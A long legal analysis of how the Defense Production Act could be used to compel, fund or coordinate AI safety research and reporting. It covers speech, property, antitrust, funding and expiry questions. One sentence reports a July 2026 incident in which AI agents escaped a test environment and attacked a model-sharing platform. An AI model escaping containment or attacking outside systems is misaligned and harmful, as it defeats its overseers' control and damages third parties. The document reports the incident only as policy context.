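The commentary on Mondaq suggests that a model's trained values are arguably expressive choices, like an editor's. If so, an order to retrain the model would force its developer to express something it rejects.

The closest Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies remove or rank posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of services the laws covered. But Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, explained that a platform engages in expression when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show. A developer could argue that it similarly applies its own standards when it trains a model to refuse certain requests.

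Barrett joined the majority but doubted that this reasoning covers every automated system. She asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if its owners let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. A model's answers depend on training that its developers only partly control, so they may resemble an editor's choices less than a ranked feed does.

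A federal judge in Florida considered AI output more directly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a suit brought by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The judge was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that early stage. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and a developer's training decisions may deserve more protection than a chatbot's individual answers.

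The purpose of the retraining would also matter. Courts would review a requirement that a model give balanced answers about elections much more strictly than a requirement that it refuse to write working attack code for a power station's control system, because the election rule targets the views the model expresses rather than what its code does. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the sale of TikTok raised First Amendment concerns, but upheld it under a moderate standard because its main purpose was to protect users' data from China. Courts might apply the same standard to a safety order with a specific security purpose, although the TikTok ruling concerned a law that Congress had directed at the company.

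A safety research floor raises fewer speech problems than retraining does, because the developer chooses its own projects and doesn't have to publish or endorse anything. Those problems would grow if officials decided which research counted based on its conclusions, or refused to count work that criticized government policy.

### Property and fair procedure

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A rated order causes little difficulty because the government pays the company's usual price. A set-aside that left chips idle without payment would be easier to challenge. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers when it made them hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to support prices.

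The growers lost ownership of their raisins, whereas a developer under a floor would keep its chips and any discoveries. Courts would therefore probably treat the floor as regulation of property, which requires payment only when the burden is severe. They would consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. A developer that lost the free use of a tenth of its computing power would probably not be owed payment.

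A reporting order can also affect property. The Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets in data submitted to a regulator can be property, so a developer would have a claim if the government promised to keep its methods secret and then gave them to a rival.

Companies could also raise two objections under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Because willfully disobeying an order is a crime, the order must state clearly what the company has to do. Prosecutors would struggle to enforce an order to "conduct appropriate safety research," but not one to "run these 12 tests by June 30." A company can also demand notice and a chance to respond, though not necessarily before the order takes effect. In *Bowles v. Willingham* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed wartime rent controls without a prior hearing because landlords could go to court afterward.

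### How a challenge would run

The developer would normally sue the official who enforces the order, as the steel companies sued Sawyer. Courts are very reluctant to issue an injunction against the president personally. The president is also not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. A company that is unsure who will act can name many defendants. Anthropic's March 2026 complaint in California named 18 agencies and 17 officials, according to Mondaq.

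Section 709 of the Defense Production Act exempts regulations issued under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking provisions, but sets its own requirements. The agency must publish the regulation, accept comments for at least 30 days and respond to them. It can put a temporary regulation into effect first if it finds that urgent and compelling circumstances make these steps impracticable. An order to one company may not count as a regulation, in which case the steps would not apply.

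The exemption does not cover the separate provisions on judicial review, so a developer can still ask a court to set aside Commerce's action as unlawful or arbitrary. Challenging the president's own finding is harder, because the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that courts cannot review how the president uses discretion that a statute leaves entirely to him. A developer therefore has a better chance arguing about what the statute authorizes and what Commerce did than about whether the president was wise to call AI safety essential.

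Because refusal risks prosecution, the developer would probably obey while it sued. It could ask for a temporary restraining order, which Rozenshtein notes a court can sometimes grant within days, and then for a preliminary injunction lasting through the case. For either, it would have to show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm a court could not later repair, and that the balance of interests favors it. Handing over secret test methods is a good example of such harm. Losing a month of computing time is less clearly irreparable, since the government would say it could pay for the loss later.

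Truman's lawyers made the same argument about payment. Black replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation for property that officials had taken unlawfully. A developer could cite this doubt to explain why it needs an injunction at the start. To seek money instead, it would usually have to go to a separate court, the Court of Federal Claims.

The steel companies' case shows that courts can move quickly and that an early win may change little. The companies obeyed Truman's April 8 order "under protest" and sued at once. One judge refused a temporary restraining order on April 9. Another granted a preliminary injunction on April 30, but the court of appeals suspended it the same day. The Supreme Court agreed on May 3 to hear the case, heard argument on May 12 and ruled on June 2, 55 days after Truman's order. Even at that pace, a 30-day emergency directive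 to an AI developer could expire before the courts finished reviewing it.

A developer asked only for information could also wait for a subpoena and contest it when the government goes to court to enforce it. The government would face a lenient test. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency's demand is generally valid if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

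If one developer successfully challenges a safety obligation in court, other developers may still have to comply with it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that district judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions protecting everyone an order affects. Other developers might need to bring their own suits or join a class action, though the Court did not decide whether a judge can still set aside an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act.

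Judges would give considerable weight to the government's security findings. They are poorly placed to question an intelligence assessment that a foreign group could use a model to attack a water system, and they may see parts of the evidence only in private. But they don't defer on what a statute means, and they can reject an explanation they don't believe. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the department's stated reason appeared contrived. The August ruling that officials had retaliated against Anthropic also shows that courts can look beyond the government's claim that it acted for security reasons.

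### Which obligations are most exposed

The safety research floor is the most vulnerable of the four obligations to legal challenge. It has the weakest claim to authorization under *Youngstown*, gives courts reason to apply the major questions doctrine, and depends on a new interpretation to which courts owe no deference. Because it carries criminal penalties, it would also need to define safety research precisely. The First Amendment poses the smallest obstacle, unless officials try to control what the research concludes.

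An unpaid duty to run specified tests comes next. It would cost far less than a floor, so the major questions doctrine threatens it less, but section 705 doesn't mention experiments. If the duty also required developers to judge how dangerous their models are, it would resemble the reports that California could not defend.

A rated contract for testing is much safer, because section 101 expressly authorizes compelled contracts and the government pays. It becomes vulnerable if the developer has never done that kind of work or the contract requires changes to the model's values. The legally safest obligation is an order to report only facts the company already has, such as the size of its clusters, its planned training runs and the results of its past tests. Such an order would cost little, and it would take no property if officials kept the answers confidential. The main remaining dispute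 would be whether each question serves a purpose that section 705 allows.

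## Agreements and payments instead of compulsion

If developers accept a safety obligation voluntarily, the government does not have to show that it could have compelled them. The Defense Production Act offers two ways to get their cooperation. Section 708 gives competitors some protection from antitrust law when they make joint commitments, which matters to a developer that would do more safety research if its competitors did too. If a developer objects to the cost, the government can pay under Title III.

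### Why a joint promise is risky

A single developer can pledge 10% of its computing power to safety research without raising an antitrust problem. If several developers agree on that figure, they have to consider Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their justification. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A criminal conviction can cost a company $100 million and send an executive to prison for 10 years, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

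An agreement to do more safety research can limit output, because a developer has only so many chips. If five developers that use all their chips agree to reserve at least 10% for safety research, they have also agreed that none will use more than 90% to train and run the models it sells. Holland & Knight expects courts to treat an agreement to slow development together very differently from an agreement to invest jointly in safety while each company sets its own timetable. A minimum commitment to safety research falls between the two. Its drafters could bring it closer to joint investment by leaving out prices, release dates and plans for new models.

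Good motives might not make the agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that companies cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who claim that racing each other makes them neglect safety would be making a similar argument.

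Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California on September 18 over an alleged agreement among the companies to slow down. Six days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and the leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to "collective restraint".

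*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Sherman Act complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Public praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of an illegal agreement, but a signed promise to meet a common minimum standard would be much stronger, so developers would want legal protection before signing one.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much protection they need. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company's current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not require one (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*).

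Antitrust officials are skeptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", and Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested existing law was enough (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies.

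Existing guidance would offer little help with a joint floor. A 2014 policy statement from the two agencies covers sharing technical information about cyber threats, but not agreements about how much to develop. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. Just Security notes that this often takes months, although in April 2020 the department cleared a plan by five medical distributors within days. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages for joint research ventures that notify the government. However, it generally excludes agreements that restrict or require members' research outside the venture, and under a floor each developer would be doing its own research.

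### Section 708, step by step

Section 708 offers stronger protection than any of these. The original 1950 version gave companies sweeping immunity for anything they did at the president's request under a voluntary agreement. The government approved 30 such agreements within a year, including some with makers of tanks and artillery shells, according to the law firm White & Case (2020). In 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with a defense that a company can raise in court, and it now attaches these steps:

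1. The president finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs".
2. The president or a Senate-confirmed official sponsors the agreement. An official acting for the president must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least 10 days before approaching companies, and get the Attorney General's approval to do so.
3. The sponsor develops the agreement with the companies at meetings that the Justice Department and the FTC attend. The sponsor announces each meeting at least seven days ahead, keeps a full transcript, and lets the public in unless the discussion involves protected matters such as classified information or trade secrets.
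4. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC, must then find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve its purpose, and that the companies could not reasonably achieve it without an agreement.
5. The companies carry out the agreement, often through detailed "plans of action" that need the same approvals. They keep records for officials to inspect, and the Justice Department and the FTC monitor them.
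6. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. The Attorney General can change or end it sooner.

Under Executive Order 13603, the head of any agency with powers under the Act can sponsor an agreement. The Commerce Department would be the natural sponsor for an agreement covering AI developers generally, and the Defense Department for one about military models.

The president could probably make the required finding about AI. The president might cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

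The Attorney General's finding would be harder to make, because someone would have to explain why each developer couldn't set its own minimum. The best answer is competitive pressure. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. But Anthropic has since promised on its own to give outside evaluators employee-like access to its systems, which suggests that some commitments don't require an agreement. The employees' statement could also hurt the companies in court, since the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit cite it as an early sign of coordination.

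### What the defense covers

The Defense Production Act gives nobody immunity from antitrust law except where section 708 specifically provides it. A company that relies on this section's antitrust defense must prove that it followed the required procedure, that it stayed within the scope of the agreement, and that the government authorized and actively supervised the agreement. The defense fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

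The defense applies to federal and state antitrust law but not to other countries' competition laws, so European authorities could still investigate. It also applies only to agreements that the president or a delegate initiates, so a later approval would not protect anything the developers may have agreed on among themselves in September 2026.

Companies can also use section 708 as a defense to some claims for breach of contract, but only if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out the agreement during an emergency. A developer that canceled a customer's computing time to meet a routine safety quota would probably have to pay damages.

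### The pandemic agreement and its successors

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sponsored the best-known recent agreement during the pandemic. Manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies joined it to coordinate how they shared information, according to the Congressional Research Service. They could report stocks, production plans and shortages to FEMA, which could then work with them on where supplies should go. The agreement set no production quotas.

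In May 2020, FEMA held a public meeting to develop the agreement, which took effect on August 17. The first plan of action, on protective equipment, followed in December. In 2021, FEMA added plans for other supplies, including test kits, drugs and medical gases. Seven months from meeting to first plan is too slow for an emergency caused by a dangerous model, though it might be acceptable for a research program lasting years. FEMA also acknowledged that it may not have had enough trained staff to manage its use of the Act in the pandemic.

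The Energy Department has since set up a consortium under section 708 to secure the supply of nuclear fuel. The Justice Department approved its agreements, but Mondaq's *DOJ Antitrust Approval of DOE Defense Production Act Consortium Agreements* stresses that approval does not make the antitrust defense an absolute immunity.

The Pentagon plans to use section 708 with munitions suppliers. President Trump invoked it in a memorandum of June 11, 2026, to address limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and parts that take a long time to make. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary for industrial base policy, said the agreements would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude" on problems the Pentagon put to them. Roque (2026) reports in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* that Cadenazzi had been pushing for the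 idea for nine months.

All three programs aim to increase or protect the supply of physical goods. An agreement on safety research would use the same procedure to change how companies divide their existing capacity. No agency appears to have tried using it for that purpose.

### A sketch of an agreement on computing power

Suppose the Commerce Department sponsors an agreement among five developers with 100,000 AI chips each. Its main terms might be:

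- For one year, each developer devotes at least 10% of its computing power to safety research, measured in chip-hours every quarter.
- Only research on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control counts, and each developer chooses its own projects within those subjects.
- Developers report their figures and projects to Commerce but not to each other, and Commerce publishes only whether each one met the minimum.
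- Developers may share safety findings at supervised meetings, but may not discuss prices, customers or release dates.

The five developers would commit 438 million chip-hours, worth about $1.1 billion at the $2.50 per chip-hour used earlier to price a set-aside. The government would pay only for supervision, and would also get a common definition of safety research and regular figures it could audit. A developer that deliberately gave Commerce false figures could face prosecution, because lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime.

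Section 708 would not let Commerce force anyone to join or stay. FEMA's agreement let participants withdraw, and an AI agreement would probably have to do the same to count as voluntary. A developer outside the agreement could put all of its chips into its products, which would tempt the others to leave. The five developers could agree on a financial penalty for leaving, but the Attorney General would have to find that the penalty was necessary too. The agreement by itself also would not stop a developer from counting existing work toward what it had agreed to do.

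A customer who sued could argue that section 708 is not meant for this. Its heading refers to "preparedness programs and expansion of production capacity and supply", while the floor would take capacity away from products. The text is broader and allows agreements that help provide for the national defense. An article on Lawfare also argues that using Title VII, which contains section 708, to govern frontier models runs counter to the marginal role Congress intended for that title. That objection is stronger against compulsory reports than against an agreement that developers are free to refuse. Still, the participants would be relying on an untested reading and would bear the burden of proof if someone sued.

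### Paying for research under Title III

The government could avoid the antitrust problem by paying each developer separately. It could also enforce the work by withholding money from any developer that didn't do it.

Section 303 is the most useful part of Title III for funding AI safety work. It covers purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies, and agencies have used it for awards that resemble grants. One of its stated purposes is to move emerging technologies from commercial research into defense use. A project to turn a laboratory method for detecting deceptive models into a tool for the armed forces would fit that purpose well, but general research on making chatbots more truthful would not.

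The president must first determine personally that:

- the industrial resource, material or critical technology item is essential to the national defense
- American industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time without government action
- the proposed payment is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need

The second condition is easier for the government to meet because developers have only a weak incentive to do safety research. The third would be harder to meet if an agency could buy the same work through an ordinary research contract, which needs no presidential determination.

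If payments to address one shortfall would exceed $50 million in total, the government must notify the House and Senate committees that oversee the Act, and Congress must authorize the spending by law. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $50 million would pay for about 2,300 chips for a year. A larger program would need an act of Congress or a waiver.

The president can waive the determinations and the limit during a national emergency, or to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. The Congressional Research Service reports that presidents have done this fairly regularly. Trump used the waiver in a series of energy determinations in April 2026, and Biden used it for supply chains in February 2023. So available funding restrains a president more than the limit does.

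Section 302 allows direct loans, including to nonprofit research corporations, and section 301 allows the government to guarantee private loans. If these total more than $50 million, the government must notify the committees but doesn't need a new law. Because borrowers have to repay them, loans could work for a company that plans to sell testing services, but not for a group that publishes its findings for free.

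The money comes mainly from the Defense Production Act Fund, which the Secretary of Defense manages. The Act authorizes $133 million a year for it, and any unspent balance above $750 million at the end of a year generally returns to the Treasury. Congress has often added more, including $1 billion in 2025. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 includes $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. An AI safety program would have to compete with these priorities for funding.

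The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan listed Title III among the ways to fund new manufacturing technologies, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *Trump Administration Issues AI Action Plan and Series of AI Executive Orders* (2025). That same month, the Pentagon read section 303 broadly when it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company. The section does not expressly mention buying shares.

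Government payments to the largest developers could replace money they would have spent anyway. The government would probably add more research by funding independent testing companies and smaller laboratories that lack computing power. Section 303 generally limits support to businesses in the United States and Canada, and in some circumstances Australia and the United Kingdom, but an agency could still fund universities through its ordinary research programs. Title III could lapse on December 11, so an agency planning a long project would need to sign and fund the contract before then.

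### What developers agreed to in 2026

The voluntary arrangements the government adopted in 2026 don't appear to rest on section 708 or Title III. In early June, Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), which set up the framework under which developers may submit "covered frontier models" for government testing before release. *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* (The Decoder) reports that the order also told the Defense Department, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency to work with the AI industry to create a clearinghouse for software flaws.

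The government needs no compulsory power to test a model that a company provides voluntarily, and the order's ban on mandatory approval leaves developers free to refuse. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the export controls imposed on Anthropic's models less than two weeks after the order contradicted this promise and showed other developers that the program was not really voluntary. That seems a fair description of the pressure on developers, although Commerce relied on export law and not on the June order.

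On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies promised to have:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from hacking or gaining access they should not have
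- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix problems
- an independent outside auditor to assess the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work and receive reports

The Accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The signers accepted only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". If a company falsely claimed in public to have an outside auditor, the FTC might be able to treat the claim as deceptive, but a company that openly withdrew from the Accord would be much harder to pursue.

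The controls, audits and board oversight in the Accord do not commit its signers to any amount of safety research, so a company could keep every promise without spending more on that research than it did before. Under the June order, a developer can likewise submit a model for testing without studying how to make the next one safer.

The signers also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards", which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. A presidential signature doesn't give them the antitrust defense in section 708, which requires a sponsoring official, announced meetings and a published finding by the Attorney General.

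Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate federal policy. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it, and its other leaders are Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), so it cannot sponsor a section 708 agreement in its own name or require anything of a developer.

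At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Clayton said the group had also set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the Accord, as quoted in RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The Force does not appear to have published any findings since. Its report on AI's risks and the federal government's role in regulating AI is due within 120 days of the announcement, around February 1, 2027.

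## How such obligations end: revocation, expiry and amendment

An order under the Defense Production Act binds a company only while the president chooses to keep it and the Act remains in force, which depends on Congress. President Biden created a reporting duty in October 2023, and his successor ended it less than 15 months later. Most of the Act then lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025, and Congress has since extended it three times, each time by less than a year. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031 and change its terms.

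### The revocation of January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, listed it among dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda without discussing it separately. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order on the ground that it hindered innovation.

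Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which directed his advisers on science, AI and national security to work with agencies to review what the agencies had done under the revoked order. The agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. If they could not do this at once, they had to grant every exemption that the existing rules allowed. The White House argued that Biden's requirements burdened companies and threatened America's lead. Trump did not claim in either order that section 705 failed to authorize the reports, so the legal dispute over the 2023 order remains open.

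The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left Commerce's authority to survey companies, which came from section 705 and the standing delegation of 2012. Neither January order changed these. Commerce could have kept asking the same questions in an ordinary industrial base assessment. It does not appear to have done so, and it never finalized the rule it proposed in September 2024. A later president could restart the surveys without new legislation, as long as the Act is in force.

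Critics of the revocation objected that the government had given up a compulsory source of information about the largest training runs. Supporters could answer that leading developers already shared some test results voluntarily. It is hard to tell how much useful information officials lost, because developers' answers were confidential by law and Commerce does not appear to have published any findings. The administration's later conduct somewhat supports the critics. In June 2026 it asked developers to submit models for testing and then imposed export controls on Anthropic in a dispute over a model's safeguards. Reports under the old rule would have covered Anthropic's own tests, but not necessarily the flaw that Amazon's researchers found.

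### What a final regulation would have changed

Trump could end the reporting duty in a day because a new president can withdraw an executive order without notice or a hearing. A final regulation would have stayed in force until Commerce repealed it. Under section 709, Commerce would ordinarily have had to take public comments on the repeal first, unless it could justify a temporary regulation.

Commerce would also have needed to give a reasoned explanation for repealing the AI rule. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts because the agency had not adequately justified the repeal. Insurance companies brought that case, but it is less clear who would have sued over the AI rule. The developers would have welcomed the repeal, and an advocacy group would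 have struggled to show that it had lost anything, since the public never saw the reports.

Commerce could also have left the rule in place and stopped using it. The proposed rule depended on the Bureau of Industry and Security sending questions to each developer that notified it, so the bureau could have ended most of the reporting by sending none. Courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. Similarly, the Trump administration apparently stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule on exports before removing it from the regulations.

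Issuing the final AI rule quickly would probably have kept the duty in force for some months, but it might have made the duty harder to reimpose later. The Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress cancel rules that agencies issued in the last months of the previous Congress. This takes simple majorities and the president's signature, and the agency then cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law. Comments on the AI rule closed on October 11, 2024, so even a quick final version would almost certainly have come late enough for the new Congress to cancel it.

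A rated contract for safety work is somewhat more durable. A new administration could cancel it, since the government can normally end federal contracts for its own convenience, but the government would then have to pay for the work done and some of the costs of stopping.

### Four expiry dates in 15 months

Congress has never made the Act's main powers permanent. It has reauthorized parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service. The last long extension, passed in 2018, expired on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began. Most of the Act then lapsed until November 12, when the law that ended the shutdown revived it through January 30, 2026. The annual defense authorization act, signed on December 18, 2025, moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026.

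Section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, the stopgap that Trump signed on September 2, moved the expiry date in the Defense Production Act from September 30, 2026 to December 11, 2026. It made no other change to the Defense Production Act (Congressional Record, 2026). No later extension appears to have become law by early December.

An agency that imposed a one-year obligation at any time since November 2025 would have needed Congress to act again before the year was over. Commerce's one-year directive on tungsten scrap and battery waste has this problem because its legal basis, section 101, expires 106 days after the restrictions took effect. A safety research floor would face the same risk, and developers might delay expensive changes, hoping the Act would lapse first.

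Congress can also revive the Act retroactively. According to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, the Act expired on October 20, 1990, and Congress restored it on August 17, 1991, with effect from the day it had expired. It expired again on March 1, 1992, and almost eight months later Congress passed another backdated extension. But the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, so a company that refused a new order during a gap could not later be criminally punished for it, even if Congress backdated the law.

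The 1990 lapse lasted through the entire Gulf War. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush issued Executive Order 12742, which let agencies give priority to military orders under older, permanent statutes. One of them, section 18 of the Selective Service Act, covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the Energy Department. Section 18 might cover an AI model the Pentagon buys, but it would be a poor basis for ordering a testing service and no basis for ordering research to protect the public.

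### What survives a lapse

Four sections of the Act have no expiry date: section 104 on price controls and weapons work, section 707 on protection from damages, section 708 on voluntary agreements, and section 721, which lets the government review foreign investments. None of them would let the government order a developer to report on its models or do safety research.

Under section 717(c), as codified in the U.S. Code, the expiry of part of the Act does not affect the carrying out of "any contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation entered into pursuant to" the Act before the expiry date. Suppose a developer accepted a rated order in November to test a model by January 31. If the Act lapses on December 11, the developer still has a contract and must finish the work.

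The tests are less certain to keep their priority over the developer's other work. The government would argue that giving the tests priority is part of carrying out the contract. The developer could answer that the priority came from section 101, which has expired, and that the contract itself requires only a result by a certain date. The government has the better argument, because a rated contract without its rating would be a different obligation. The developer would also have a practical reason to keep putting the tests first, since section 707 would probably still protect it from liability to customers whose work it delayed.

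An order that the developer has not yet accepted has less protection if the Act lapses. If an agency sent a DO order on December 1, the developer would have 15 working days to answer, until December 22. If the Act lapsed before the developer accepted, there would be no contract for section 717(c) to protect, and the developer could argue that nothing required it to accept.

A floor or other allocation order would probably end when section 101 does. Commerce would have imposed the duty, so the developer would not have "entered into" it. The government could call the duty an "other obligation", but those words follow a list of contracts, guarantees and commitments, which suggests they refer to arrangements that both sides agreed to.

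A lapse does not excuse earlier violations. Section 706 lets the government bring or continue a suit or prosecution over anything a company did before the relevant power expired. Section 706 also expires, but a general law, 1 U.S.C. § 109, preserves penalties and liabilities under temporary statutes unless they provide otherwise. A developer that ignored a valid survey in November could therefore still face charges in January.

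### Whether the information power lasts two more years

Section 705, as printed in the U.S. Code, lets the president obtain information "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter". On its own, this wording would keep a reporting order in force until December 2028 if the Act lapsed on December 11, 2026. But section 717 ends all of Title VII except its permanent sections, and section 705 is not one of them. The Act therefore appears both to end the power immediately and to continue it for two years.

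The government would argue that the two-year clause would be meaningless if section 705 expired with everything else, and courts try to avoid readings that leave some of a statute's words without effect. It would also argue that the specific clause should prevail over the general expiry date. A developer would reply that Congress has repeatedly revised the list of permanent sections and has never added section 705. No court appears to have decided the question.

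The government has the better argument, but an AI survey might fail even if that argument succeeded, because the information must still help the government enforce or administer the Act. Once the powers over contracts and financing had expired, there would be less to administer. Questions about an old rated contract would clearly qualify. Commerce could also rely on the sentence about industry studies, but a developer would argue that a study has little use under the Act when the government can no longer act on the results. A cautious drafter would therefore treat the two years as time to finish an existing inquiry, not as authority to begin a new one.

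Section 4818 of title 10, *Data collection authority of President*, could fill part of the gap. It uses almost the same words as section 705 but serves a group of laws on the defense industrial base. It is outside the Act, so the Act's expiry date does not apply to it. The president must first issue regulations controlling its use, and could then ask only questions that help administer those defense laws. It could therefore better support a survey of developers that supply the military than a survey of every company with a large model.

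### What H.R. 7688 would change

The House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688 on April 15, 2026, by a vote of 41–0. According to the Congressional Research Service, no senator had introduced a companion bill by August 13. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) contains the committee's text.

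| Proposed change | Effect on a reporting order | Effect on a safety research order |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency required to control the civilian market in a material | None | None on a testing contract, but could restrict a floor tied to chip supplies |
| Statutory fine raised from $10,000 to $100,000 | Small | Small |
| "Appropriate" removed from sections 101 and 705 | Broad questions harder to justify | Floor harder to justify |
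| New subcommittee on emerging technology | Could help show why questions are needed | Could help show a defense need |
| Expiry moved to 2031 | Reports could continue for years | Longer contracts become practical |
| Challenges heard only by the D.C. Circuit | Developer cannot choose its court | Same |

The Congressional Research Service reads the emergency requirement as covering Title I generally, so the president could use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill's text appears narrower, because it adds the requirement to section 101(b), which restricts these powers only when they are used to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". An ordinary rated order does not do that, so the Pentagon could probably still order tests without an emergency.

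The requirement would matter more to a scheme that released AI chips only to developers that agreed to a minimum level of safety research. The president would need a declared emergency, and the control on chips could last only a year, plus up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that national defense required it. The president could easily declare an emergency, but the time limit would be an obstacle to making the research minimum permanent.

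A higher fine would do little to make a frontier developer comply. At the earlier price of $2.50 per chip-hour, a company running 100,000 chips uses $100,000 of computing time in 24 minutes. The general federal law on fines, 18 U.S.C. § 3571, probably already allows fines of $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for a company, because the Act does not exempt itself from that law.

The changes in wording could affect a court case more than the fine would. The bill would shorten the phrase "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" in section 705 to "necessary", and it would limit industry studies to information "essential" to them. Questions about the size of a developer's clusters could meet that test, but an open-ended request for "other information" almost certainly could not. The bill would also forbid collecting sensitive personal information, which might prevent Commerce from asking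 for names of employees with access to model weights.

The bill would also delete "or appropriate" from section 101 and keep "necessary". The president would still decide what he "deems necessary", so a court would have reason to defer to him on an ordinary testing contract. But the government could no longer rely on "appropriate", a word the Supreme Court has treated as a sign of flexibility, and this would weaken an already poor argument for a floor.

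Other parts of the bill would help the government. The bill would add public health emergency preparedness to the definition of national defense, giving Commerce a firmer basis for asking whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. It would also let agencies waive regulations to speed up the purchase of "critical technologies". That term comes from the law on foreign investment, where it includes some technologies under export controls, so it would probably cover advanced AI chips and might cover some models. An agency might try to waive the rule that lets a developer reject work it does not normally perform, but the waiver would not settle whether section 101 allows the government to compel such work.

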